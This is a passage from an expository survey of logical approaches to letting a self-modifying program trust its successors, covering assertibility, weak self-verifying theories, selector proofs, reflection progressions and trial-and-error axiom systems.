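One commenter doubted that an agent should imitate its copy at all. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take action *a*, the agent could conclude that *a* must be safe and take it, whatever *a* was. Some version of the agent therefore has to check that the action is safe. The problem statement now specifies that the copy decided without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of imitation began with an agent that decided for itself.

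The last test is whether an agent can trust itself exactly as it is. An agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself, because it cannot prove that it will be safe if it continues. Using either of the two chains, such an agent can continue only by moving to the next theory, so it has to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. An agent with κ can leave its code unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that even this agent fails the test in spirit, because it trusts its future self only because that self is later in time, when fewer steps remain.

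## Systems that vouch for their own soundness or consistency

Several logicians have looked for a theory that can prove its own soundness or consistency. Löb's and Gödel's theorems rest on assumptions about a theory's logic, how much arithmetic it contains and exactly which statement about itself it is meant to prove. Each of the systems below drops at least one of these assumptions.

### Assertible instead of true

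Weaver's answer to his four problems of trust was to replace truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Write ■A for "A is assertible". Weaver adopts six axioms:

- ■(A or B) ↔ (■A or ■B)
- ■(A and B) ↔ (■A and ■B)
- If ■A(*n*) for some *n*, then ■(∃*n* A(*n*))
- ■(∀*n* A(*n*)) ↔ ∀*n* ■A(*n*)
- ■(A → B) → (■A → ■B)
- A → ■A, for every A (he calls this one "capture")

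He gives up any axiom or rule that leads from ■A back to A. He also gives up classical logic for intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume "A or not A" for every sentence. He still assumes it for the sentences of ordinary arithmetic, but not for those that contain ■.

A version of the liar paradox shows why he needs both restrictions. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, capture would make it assertible, which contradicts L. So the system proves ¬L, which is not yet a contradiction. But if ■L implied L, then ¬L would imply that L is not assertible. That is L itself, so the system would prove both L and ¬L. Assuming "■L or not ■L" would also let the system prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. In the first case, L and ¬L are both assertible, so 0 = 1 is too. In the second case, L is true, which contradicts ¬L, so the same conclusion follows.

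Now take a theory S that contains PA. Add the six axioms, extend induction to sentences that mention ■, and add a "jump axiom" which says that all these other axioms are assertible. The resulting system, S■, can prove that all its own theorems are assertible:

1. The jump axiom covers every axiom except itself, and capture covers the jump axiom.
2. Every other line of a proof follows from earlier lines A and A → B. If those are assertible, so is B, by the fifth axiom. (The fourth deals with statements about all numbers.)
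3. By induction on the length of the proof, every theorem is assertible.

S■ therefore proves, as a single sentence, that □A implies ■A for every A. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the conclusion is ■A rather than A. S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By the argument in Weaver's impossibility proof, S■ proves that for every *n*, it can prove that *n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and the fourth axiom combines them into a single assertible statement of consistency.

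An agent uses these results through what Weaver calls the box rule, under which ■A permits any action that A would permit. The rule solves all four problems. For example, an agent that has proved "A or □A" can now act, because A implies ■A by capture and □A implies ■A by the result above.

The axioms alone don't show that the box rule is safe. They would all be true if every sentence were assertible, so if S is consistent, S■ can never prove that some sentence is not assertible. Weaver proves from outside the system that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S■ does not prove A, ■A, ■■A, and so on. For example, if S is PA and the agent proves ■A, where A says that a certain program sorts every list, then the program does sort every list.

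S must be sound. If S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", S■ is still consistent, but it proves ■(0 = 1). It therefore proves ■A for every A, so the box rule would permit any action.

### Licensing a successor with ■

The box rule lets an agent act on a proof that an assistant has found. Approving a successor that will act on its own is harder, because the agent has to endorse all the successor's judgements in advance. Weaver notes that the designers could avoid the problem by letting the second program think but not act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

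His solution for successors that do act uses an endless series of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … in which each is one more than the next. Agent number *i* may take an action once it has proved that the action leads to ■■…■G, where G is the goal and the number of ■s is κᵢ. Suppose the first agent can prove that the second will follow this rule and will take some action. It can then reason as follows:

1. Whatever the second agent does, the system proves that this action leads to G with κ₂ ■s in front.
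2. Whatever the system proves is assertible, which adds one more ■.
3. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, activating the second agent leads to G with κ₁ ■s in front, as the first agent's rule requires.

All the agents use the same theory, so none is weaker than its parent. But the licence no longer has a clear meaning. κ₁ exceeds κ₁₀₀₁ by 1,000, and by the same reasoning it is at least as large as any whole number, so it can't be an ordinary number. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He assumes without proof that his safety result carries over to this system.

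The licence fails the procrastination test. The argument requires only that the second agent take some action, and activating a third agent counts as one. If the goal is for some agent to press a button, each agent may pass the job to the next, so that none ever presses it. Weaver's original result does not rule this out, because it covers only ordinary numbers of ■s.

Replacing κ₁ with an ordinary number such as 1,000 would prevent endless delay. The 1,001st agent would need a proof of G itself, with no ■ in front, so it could not pass the job on by this argument. That brings back a fixed limit on the number of handovers, although the theory would stay the same throughout.

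### Dropping a step from Löb's proof

Löb's theorem follows from a self-referential sentence and the three properties of □ called checking, chaining and repetition. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief have the same three properties. In these logics, repetition means that if an agent knows something, it also knows that it knows it.

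The usual logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can consider sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3", Löb's theorem implies that it knows every sentence, including false ones. Logics of belief have a similar problem, because they assume that the agent never believes a contradiction, but Löb's theorem implies that it does.

Ahrenbach drops the repetition condition, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. One of the two replacement logics adds a weaker condition, that an agent who believes φ does not rule out that it knows φ. Without repetition, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step from □L to □□L.

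But these logics still contain a contradiction if the agent can consider self-referential sentences. They keep the assumption that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves. Let N be the sentence "I do not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know N. This conclusion is N itself, so the logic has proved N, and by the rule the agent does know it. The argument doesn't use repetition. It fails in Weaver's system because that system has no step from ■A to A.

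The argument doesn't affect belief, since logics of belief don't assume that an agent's beliefs are true. For the same reason, a parent that knows what its successor will believe can't conclude that the successor will be right. A program that relies on proofs in PA can't give up repetition, because PA proves □φ → □□φ whatever the program's designers assume.

### Theories with less arithmetic

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories that contain enough arithmetic, and the logician Dan Willard constructed several that contain slightly less. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes theories that include their own consistency as an axiom. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would produce an inconsistent theory.

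One kind of Willard theory takes subtraction and division as basic and cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's argument builds long formulas and proofs out of shorter ones, and their code numbers grow so fast that a theory like this cannot prove they all exist. The theory's consistency axiom covers only semantic tableaux, a restricted style of proof that cannot use one theorem as a lemma for another. A theory must give up more to prove its consistency for ordinary proofs. Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others showed that a natural theory cannot do this if it proves that every number has a next one, so some of Willard's theories give up that principle too.

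Since a Willard theory has its consistency as an axiom, the proof is one line long. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, wanted a more natural example, in which consistency follows from axioms about sets. The theory has these axioms:

- Sets with the same elements are equal.
- If a formula picks out some of the elements of a set, those elements form a set.
- For every set there is a smallest level that contains all its elements. The levels start with the empty set, and each later one consists of all the subsets of the level before. The first six have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 elements.
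- The number 0 exists, the number 1 exists, and so on, with a separate axiom for each number.

The theory can prove, for each particular number, that it has a next one. It can't prove that every number does, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite set of these axioms is true in some finite universe with a largest number.

The consistency proof relies on the same fact. Suppose *p* is the code of a proof of a contradiction. The proof assumes the existence only of numbers smaller than *p*, so some finite universe satisfies every axiom it uses. Every line of the proof would then be true in that universe, including the contradiction, which is impossible. This argument works within the theory because whenever the number *p* exists, so does a level with enough elements to build the finite universe. Pakhomov works out the details by translating between this theory and a weak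 theory of arithmetic with exponentiation.

Neither kind of theory is much use for reasoning about programs. To prove that a program that adds 1 to its input always returns an answer, a theory must prove that every number has a next one, which Pakhomov's theory cannot do. A Willard theory without products cannot prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always returns an answer. These theories can still prove some Π1 statements, such as that a program never does a certain thing. A Willard theory also stays consistent if further true Π1 statements are added as axioms.

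### Consistency as a list of statements

In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency without any weakening, and that Gödel's theorem seems to prevent this only because logicians state consistency in the wrong way. He first made this argument in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019).

The consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) is usually stated as the single sentence "for every *x*, *x* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". But the axioms of PA are also true in structures that contain extra, infinite "numbers". In some of these structures, one of the infinite numbers satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1" without coding an actual proof. Artemov concludes that the sentence is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent, because consistency concerns only finite proofs. He replaces it with an infinite list: 0 is not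 the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not such a code, and so on.

To prove a whole list, he requires a "selector proof", which has two parts:

- a selector, which is a computable function that takes any *n* and returns a proof in PA of the *n*th statement
- a verifier, which is a single proof in PA that the selector always succeeds.

Textbooks often use selectors without saying so. For example, they prove the principle of complete induction by showing how to derive it for any given formula.

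Artemov's selector takes a proof *d* in PA and finds its most complex formula. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Using the truth definition for that formula's level, the selector constructs a proof that every axiom in *d* is true and that each step preserves truth. Every line of *d* is therefore true, so *d* cannot be a proof of the false statement 0 = 1. PA can verify that this method works for every *d*.

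Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, thought this kind of result had been known for a long time. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objected that it is much too easy to prove that PA proves every statement on the list. The proof uses the two-case argument from Weaver's impossibility proof, which he traced to a 1962 paper by Solomon Feferman. This argument works for any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, even PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom.

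Heck granted that proving every statement on a list differs from proving that every statement on the list is provable. PA proves each case of the theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. But the truth of the theorem is no reason to think that PA also proves that every case is provable in PA.

Artemov answers that the selector must come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. This excludes what he calls "gerrymandered" selectors, which derive the required statement from the contradiction if there is one. Heck replied that Artemov's own argument is just an informal proof of the statement that was too easy to prove.

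In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) tries to build the distinction into the definition by requiring the selector to identify the finitely many axioms that *d* uses, find a proof that those axioms are consistent, and infer that *d* is not a proof of 0 = 1. Grobner shows that ZF has such a selector, and so does every theory of arithmetic that extends PA. Read literally, the second result still covers PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom, since that theory proves every statement, including the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. Human judgement is therefore still needed to tell a genuine consistency proof from a sham one. Artemov accepts this, and points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also relies on judgement to exclude artificial definitions of provability such as Rosser's.

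### What a selector proof lets a program approve

To approve a successor, a parent needs a general statement about every proof the successor might find, which the list doesn't supply. Grobner shows that PA is consistent with all the statements on the list and "PA is inconsistent" taken together, and stresses that selector proofs give no general step from "provable" to "true".

The program could instead have a rule, like the one in Milawa, that lets it act on selector proofs directly. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, showed that if F is a property that a program can check mechanically, PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then every number has property F". So for Π1 statements, acting on selector proofs is equivalent to adding the consistency of PA as an axiom.

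This is enough to approve some successors. If PA is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true, so the program can approve a successor that acts only on ordinary PA proofs of Π1 statements. But it cannot approve an exact copy of itself in this way. The copy would act on every Π1 statement that follows from PA and the consistency of PA, and those statements are all true only if this stronger theory is consistent. By Gadsby's result, PA has no selector proof of the stronger theory's consistency. The program therefore gains one step in strength over PA, but its successor must do without selector proofs.

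### Why consistency is too weak

A proof that the successor's theory is consistent would not be enough for most specifications. Suppose the successor uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent if PA is. Someone then proposes a sorting program that searches for a contradiction in PA and merge sorts its input once it finds one. The theory proves that the search will end and hence that the program sorts every list. In reality the program searches forever, but a gate that accepted proofs in this theory would let it replace a working sorter. The theory even has a selector proof of its own consistency, of the kind Grobner defines, because it extends PA.

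A deadline in the specification would prevent this particular mistake, because the specification would then be a Π1 statement.

In the theories of Willard and Pakhomov, a proof of consistency may not justify trusting even Π1 theorems. The usual argument for trusting them assumes that if a theorem had a counterexample *n*, the theory could prove that *n* is one, which would contradict the theorem. But the code of that proof is generally much larger than *n*, and these theories cannot prove that such a large number always exists. A parent program that used one of these theories could therefore prove that its successor will never derive a contradiction, but could not use this argument to conclude that the successor's theorems about programs are true.

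## The difference between rewriting axioms and adding new ones

A program that cannot prove its theory sound could adopt soundness as a new axiom. Its programmers never wrote that axiom, though they presumably believed the theory was sound when they chose it. Whether the program has departed from its original theory depends on what counts as new, since some changes to a list of axioms add no theorems.

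### Four changes to PA

A program whose theory is Peano arithmetic (PA) could:

- restate the axioms in an equivalent form, for example by sorting the induction axioms into levels according to the complexity of their formulas
- add a definition, such as a symbol for "is prime"
- add the soundness schema for PA
- add an independent axiom that doesn't follow even from the soundness of PA, such as the consistency of second-order arithmetic, a much stronger theory about numbers and sets of numbers.

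PA can fully justify a restatement of its axioms or the definition of a new symbol. A mechanical procedure turns every proof in the new system into a proof in the old one, either by deriving the restated axioms or by writing out "has exactly two divisors" wherever the new symbol occurs. PA can prove that this procedure always works, much as Milawa's users had to prove the fidelity of a new checker. Adding the definition gives a conservative extension, because the new system proves nothing new in the old language.

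By Löb's theorem, PA cannot justify its own soundness schema. People who trust PA still have a reason to accept the schema, but that reason doesn't extend to the consistency of second-order arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic proves everything that PA with the schema proves. If PA with the schema proved that second-order arithmetic is consistent, then second-order arithmetic would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So if second-order arithmetic is consistent, a program could add either the statement that it is consistent or the negation of that statement to PA and the schema without causing a contradiction, and trust in PA gives no reason to prefer the true one.

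A program may be unable to tell a restatement from an addition. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, consider an endless list of extra axioms for PA: 0 is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in second-order arithmetic, 1 is not such a code, and so on. If second-order arithmetic is consistent, PA already proves each item by checking the number, so the list adds no theorems. But PA can't prove that the list adds no theorems. If it could, it would also prove that if PA is consistent, so is second-order arithmetic, which the argument above rules out. A gate that requires proof that a change is only a restatement would therefore reject the list.

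### Goodstein's theorem

Some theorems about ordinary numbers cannot be proved in PA only because PA lacks its own soundness schema. The best-known example concerns sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in the 1940s. To form one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and so on. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue.

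The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts from 4 begins like this:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The proof uses the ordinals in the last column, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, but subtracting 1 always makes it smaller. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so the sequence must end. Kirby and Paris (1982) calculate in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* that the sequence from 4 takes 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

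Kirby and Paris also proved that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. The ordinals in these sequences are all smaller than ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can prove, for each tower of ωs, that ordinals below that tower cannot decrease forever, but taller towers require induction on more complex formulas. Kirby and Paris showed that each level of induction is enough to prove the theorem for starting numbers with a certain number of layers of exponents, but not for all those with one more, so no single proof in PA covers every starting number.

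But PA can prove that the method works for towers of every height. It therefore proves "for every *m*, PA proves that the sequence from *m* reaches 0". To infer that every sequence does reach 0, it needs one instance of its soundness schema, in the form that covers all values of a variable. PA plus the schema therefore proves Goodstein's theorem. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) points out that adding the whole schema to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀.

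The sorter's gate could run into this gap. Suppose a proposed version takes a list of *m* entries, computes the Goodstein sequence from *m* until it reaches 0, and then merge sorts the list. It sorts every list, but a gate that accepts only proofs in PA can never approve it. A gate that also uses the soundness schema can, provided the specification sets no deadline. (A list of four entries would outlast the universe.)

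### Progressions of theories

The enlarged theory has its own soundness schema, so the program can repeat the step. The program would start from PA, and each successor would use a stronger theory than its parent.

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked how far such repetition could go. Step ω comes after all the finite steps and combines their theories into one. Adding that theory's soundness schema gives step ω + 1, and the process continues through larger ordinals. To go beyond the finite steps, a program needs a notation, which is a mechanical rule that determines which steps exist and in what order.

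Turing proved that every true Π1 statement has a proof at step ω + 1, given a suitable notation. He conjectured that longer progressions would reach every truth of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted this for the schema Turing had used, which has one instance for each sentence. But he proved that with the stronger form, which covers all values of a variable, every true statement of arithmetic has some notation that leads to a theory proving it.

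Feferman's proof imitated the ω-rule, as *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains. This rule allows the inference from F(0), F(1), F(2), … to "every number has property F". The proof needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, found simpler proofs and much lower limits:

- ω + 1 steps are enough for every true Π3 statement, which includes every true claim that a program halts on all inputs.
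- ω² + 1 steps are enough for every true Π5 statement, and in general ωⁿ + 1 steps are enough for every true Π2*n*+1 statement.
- For each *n* above 0, some true Π2*n* statement has no proof within ωⁿ steps, whatever the notation.

These figures apply when the steps can follow any mechanical ordering that PA can prove to be an ordering. For the more restricted notations that Turing and Feferman used, Pakhomov and colleagues give an upper limit of ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1 steps instead of ωⁿ + 1.

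Gödel's first theorem still holds, because different statements need different notations. No single notation leads to proofs of all true Π1 statements. If one did, a program could list the axioms of a consistent theory that proves them all, which this theorem rules out.

### What the notation already contains

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes, shows how a notation can supply a proof. A program can arrange steps 0, 1, 2, … in the usual order, followed by ω and ω + 1. Before it places each finite step, it tests one even number. If a number fails, the program puts each remaining finite step before the previous one, so these steps form an endless descending series.

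If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this is just an unusual description of the ordinary progression. If it is false, the theories at the descending steps form an endless chain in which each proves the next consistent. PA can prove that a counterexample would produce this chain. By the Löb argument against the simplest endless chain, all the theories in this one would then be inconsistent, and so would the theory at step ω, which contains them. But the theory at step ω + 1 proves that the theory at step ω is consistent, so it proves the conjecture.

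The proof exists whether the conjecture is true or false. If it is false, the theory at ω + 1 is inconsistent and proves every statement. A program would have to establish that the conjecture is true before it could rely on this notation.

The short proof by Pakhomov and colleagues extends this pattern to every statement φ of arithmetic. For each φ, some program puts steps in an order that has an endless descent exactly when φ is false. Repeating the soundness schema along this order, and once more at the end, gives a theory that proves induction along the order and, from that, φ. This part of the argument doesn't assume that φ is true, so a false statement also has a proof of this kind, but along an order with an endless descent.

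Feferman also showed that a single, sufficiently long path through the notations can lead to every truth of arithmetic. Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths. Feferman himself stressed that such results have limited value as a source of knowledge. A program that chose a notation in order to prove φ would in effect be adding φ as an independent axiom.

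### Autonomous progressions

An autonomous progression removes this loophole. The program may move to a step only after a theory it has already reached proves that the order up to that step has no endless descent. In the Goldbach example, it would have to prove the conjecture before using the notation, so the notation would add no new information.

PA proves induction along the usual order for every ordinal below ε₀, so a program that starts from PA may take any number of steps below ε₀. Each step lets the program prove induction for larger ordinals. Adding the first soundness schema extends the range to every ordinal below ε₁, the next limit of the same kind, and after α steps the range reaches roughly ε_α. The process ends at the first ordinal α equal to ε_α, because there the range no longer exceeds the number of steps already taken.

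*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) describes the result in terms of truth predicates. We can add to PA's language a predicate for the truth of PA's sentences, then add another for truth in the extended language, and so on. The autonomous progression of soundness schemas proves the same arithmetic as PA with any finite number of these predicates and their axioms. If every step adds a new truth predicate instead of a soundness schema, the process continues to a much larger ordinal, Γ₀. Feferman used autonomous progressions to describe the mathematics implicit in accepting the natural numbers.

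PA cannot prove that adding its soundness schema is safe, so programmers have to build in the rule that allows the addition, as Milawa's author built in the rule for installing checkers. If PA is sound, so is every theory in the progression. A sorter that followed the rule would therefore keep sorting correctly while its gate accepted more and more proofs.

The first program determines every axiom that the rule ever produces. A program could list these axioms, so together they form a theory that cannot prove its own soundness. People who believe that the whole progression is sound can add its soundness as an axiom, but the rule never does. The progression also never proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic. An axiom that strong would have to come from somewhere else, such as trial, chance or outside information.

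### Whether accepting a theory commits anyone to its soundness

Feferman thought reflection principles only make explicit what somebody who accepts a theory already accepts. In 1991 he described larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Philosophers call this view the implicit commitment thesis. If it is right, a soundness axiom is not a new foundation, even though the old axioms don't imply it.

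Walter Dean objected in 2015 that it depends on why somebody accepts the theory. A theory is "epistemically stable", in his terms, if there is a coherent reason to accept it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements it cannot prove. He gave two examples:

- William Tait argued that primitive recursive arithmetic captures exactly the mathematics that deals only with finite objects and operations on them. But adding a soundness schema even to a weaker theory, elementary arithmetic, gives all the induction axioms of PA. These allow the definition of functions that Tait's finitist cannot accept.
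- Daniel Isaacson argued that PA captures exactly the truths that people can perceive from the structure of the natural numbers. He thought that Goodstein's theorem depends on hidden concepts of a higher order. The soundness schema for PA implies this theorem, so on his view it goes beyond PA in the same way.

Nicolai and Piazza add a more extreme case. Edward Nelson doubted even that 2ⁿ exists for every number *n*. A weak theory that meets his standards can express that pure logic, without any mathematical axioms, is sound. Adding this as a schema gives all of PA, which proves that 2ⁿ always exists.

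For Dean, then, a soundness axiom can be a new foundation for one person and not for another who uses the same theory. Nicolai and Piazza agree in part. They argue that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed "semantic core", which consists of the claims that its axioms are true and that truth behaves as expected, so that, for example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. This core is a conservative extension, so Tait, Isaacson and Nelson could all accept it.

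The core is so weak because it doesn't allow induction on formulas that contain the truth predicate. The usual proof that every theorem is true uses such an induction, on the length of proofs. If it were allowed, PA and the core would together prove the soundness schema. Nicolai and Piazza therefore hold that trust in the axioms is never new, but further principles, such as the soundness schema, may be new, depending on why someone accepted the theory.

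Łełyk and Nicolai defend the stronger thesis, using two principles. Invariance says that if a very weak theory can verify a simple procedure for turning proofs in one theory into proofs in another, then accepting the second brings all the commitments of the first. Axiomatic reflection says that if the weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … are all axioms, then accepting those axioms brings a commitment to "φ(*n*) for every *n*". They derive the soundness schema as follows:

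1. For every *p* and *n*, add to PA the axiom "if *p* codes a proof in PA of φ(*n*), then φ(*n*)".
2. PA already proves each of these. If *p* doesn't code such a proof, PA can check that it doesn't. If *p* does, PA proves φ(*n*).
3. The weak theory can verify step 2, so the new list is only a restatement of PA. By invariance, it brings no commitments that PA doesn't.
4. By axiomatic reflection, the new list brings a commitment to the statement that for all *p* and *n*, if *p* codes a proof of φ(*n*), then φ(*n*). This is the instance of the soundness schema for φ.

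Neither principle alone takes anyone beyond PA, but together they turn a restatement into a new axiom. The argument doesn't yield the consistency of second-order arithmetic, because the weak theory cannot prove that the corresponding list is a restatement. Łełyk and Nicolai thus distinguish the soundness schema from independent axioms. They also argue that justified belief in a theory extends to these commitments, and that the argument makes Dean's idea of epistemic stability much less appealing.

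However, their principles are stronger than they look. Whenever the weak theory can verify a simple method for proving φ(*n*) in PA for each *n*, the principles allow the step to "φ(*n*) for every *n*", which is nearly the step in dispute. Isaacson could accept axiomatic reflection for the usual axioms of PA and still reject it for a list of axioms that someone has written to include statements about PA's own proofs.

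If commitments bring further commitments, we can also repeat the argument. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, show that repeating it yields every soundness schema in the progression below step ω². They conjecture that it reaches at least ω^ω.

Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On his account, people who accept Peano arithmetic (PA) quickly also accept a theory of truth for it, or a structure that its axioms describe. They use this to prove informally that PA is sound, then forget that they used more than PA. On this view, a soundness axiom always depends on something beyond the original theory, even when nobody doubts that the theory is sound.

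Halbach also shows that repeated reflection can make a theory that seems reasonable inconsistent. The theory is PA plus a truth predicate that applies even to sentences about truth. Its axioms say that "not A" is true exactly when A is not true, that "A and B" is true exactly when both are, and that a general statement is true exactly when all its instances are. It proves no arithmetic statements that PA doesn't already prove. Each step of reflection then adds an axiom saying that all theorems of the previous theory are true. At every finite step, all the arithmetic statements the theory proves are true, but the theory at step ω + 1 is inconsistent.

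This doesn't happen to PA if PA is sound and the program uses only PA's ordinary soundness schemas. But a program that applied its rule to any theory it adopted could move from a harmless theory to a contradiction. Halbach grants that critics might call the example unreasonable from the start, but they would then need to explain what makes a theory unreasonable.

For the sorter, the dispute is about what its authors meant by their criterion. If they wanted only changes that PA proves correct, a gate that adds the soundness schema to PA has a different criterion. If they chose PA because they believed that whatever it proves is true, the new gate relies on the same belief. Either way, if PA is sound, the new gate will accept only versions that sort every list.

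## Where new axioms could come from: trial, chance and outside information

A program that keeps adding soundness schemas by a fixed rule ends up with a single theory. The same is true of any fixed program that receives no input, makes no random choices and never withdraws an axiom, even if it rewrites its rules for choosing axioms. A second program could run it and list every axiom it adopts, so Gödel's theorems apply to the whole set of axioms.

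This argument no longer applies if the program can withdraw axioms, choose them by chance or receive them from outside.

### Answers that can change

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a paper about programs that may change their answers. Suppose such a program has to determine whether second-order arithmetic is consistent. It starts with the answer "yes", searches through all possible proofs, and changes its answer to "no" if it finds a contradiction. Its final answer will be right in either case. The same method works for every theory whose axioms a program can list, but no program that has to stop and give a final answer can be right about all of these theories.

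A program settles a question in the limit if it changes its answer only finitely often and ends with the right one. In general, the program can't determine when it has reached its final answer. Godziszewski explains why in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*. If the program could predict when the last change would come, it could wait until then and output the answer, which would solve the halting problem.

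Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, applied the idea to whole theories. In an experimental logic, a mechanical rule determines which texts justify which sentences at each moment, and a justification may later lapse. A sentence is recurring if it has some justification at infinitely many moments, and stable if a single justification holds from some moment on.

A conclusion can recur without ever becoming stable. Suppose a program adopts every Π1 statement until it finds a counterexample, and suppose a faulty sorter keeps making mistakes forever, but less and less often. At any time, the program will have adopted some axiom of the form "the sorter makes no mistakes after list number *k*", from which it infers that the sorter makes only finitely many mistakes. The next mistake refutes that axiom, but by then the program has adopted another, with a larger *k*, that supports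 the same false conclusion.

Jeroslow called a logic convergent if every recurring sentence is stable, and proved that the sets of theorems of convergent logics are exactly the sets of sentences that a program can settle in the limit. Convergent logics can prove far more than any ordinary theory can. But he also proved that a consistent, convergent logic that contains PA and all the logical consequences of its own theorems misses some true Π1 statement. He adapted Gödel's proof, using a sentence N that amounts to "from some time on, this logic never justifies N" and assuming, for contradiction, that the logic proves every true Π1 statement.

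- If N is true, there is a time after which the logic never justifies N. This fact about that particular time is a true Π1 statement, so the logic proves it, and N follows. But then N is a theorem and the logic keeps justifying it, so N is false after all.
- If N is false, N is recurring and therefore stable. Some particular justification of N stays in force from a particular time on. This is also a true Π1 statement, so the logic proves it and infers that N is false. Since N is a theorem too, the logic is inconsistent.

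A program can settle in the limit each Π1 statement that PA leaves open, by treating it as true until it finds a counterexample. Godziszewski's conclusion that the sentences PA leaves open are not learnable is therefore too strong. However, a program cannot also settle in the limit everything that follows from the true Π1 statements, as the faulty sorter illustrates.

### Systems that revise their axioms

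The logician Roberto Magari introduced dialectical systems in the 1970s to model mathematicians who choose axioms by trial and error. As Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018) explain in *Trial and error mathematics*, such a system proposes sentences in a fixed order and derives consequences from those it has accepted so far. When it derives a contradiction, it finds the shortest initial part of its list that is contradictory and rejects the last axiom in that part. It then reconsiders everything after that axiom.

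For example, suppose the system accepts A, then B, and finds that they contradict each other. It rejects B and keeps A. If it later finds that A is contradictory by itself, it rejects A and proposes B again. When two axioms conflict, it therefore always rejects the later one, even if that one has more evidence behind it. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) added a mechanism that can replace a troublesome axiom with a revised version, which is closer to what mathematicians do. But if every revised version fails in turn, the system revises that one axiom forever and never settles any later axiom.

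Suppose a system starts from PA, reasons by ordinary logic and doesn't get stuck. If PA is consistent, the sentences it eventually accepts permanently form a consistent theory that settles every question of arithmetic. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because no program can list those sentences. At any moment, the system's accepted sentences include some that it will later reject, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

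The complete theory also contains some false statements. If the system proposes "PA is inconsistent" before anything that conflicts with it, the sentence will stay permanently, because it never leads to a contradiction. A better order of proposals could avoid this mistake but not every such mistake. By Jeroslow's theorem, the final theory lacks some true Π1 statement, and since it is complete, it contains the negation. It therefore implies that some search will succeed when the search never ends.

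In Magari's original systems, a program can compute in advance the maximum number of times a given proposal can fail. The first can fail only once, since nothing before it can change. The second can fail twice and the third four times, with the limit doubling for each later proposal. The program still can't determine which failure will be the last, because most proposals fail fewer times than the maximum. Amidei and colleagues show that systems which revise an axiom after every contradiction can reach a completion of PA that Magari's systems cannot.

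All these systems follow a strategy that their designers fix at the start, so the designers still determine which axioms are added and withdrawn. A self-modifying program has the further problem that withdrawing an axiom doesn't undo what the program did while it had the axiom. If the sorter installs a new version of itself because of an axiom that it later rejects, it can go back only if it has kept the old version and the new one still includes the procedure for rejecting axioms. In the meantime, it may have returned many lists out of order.

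### Axioms chosen by chance

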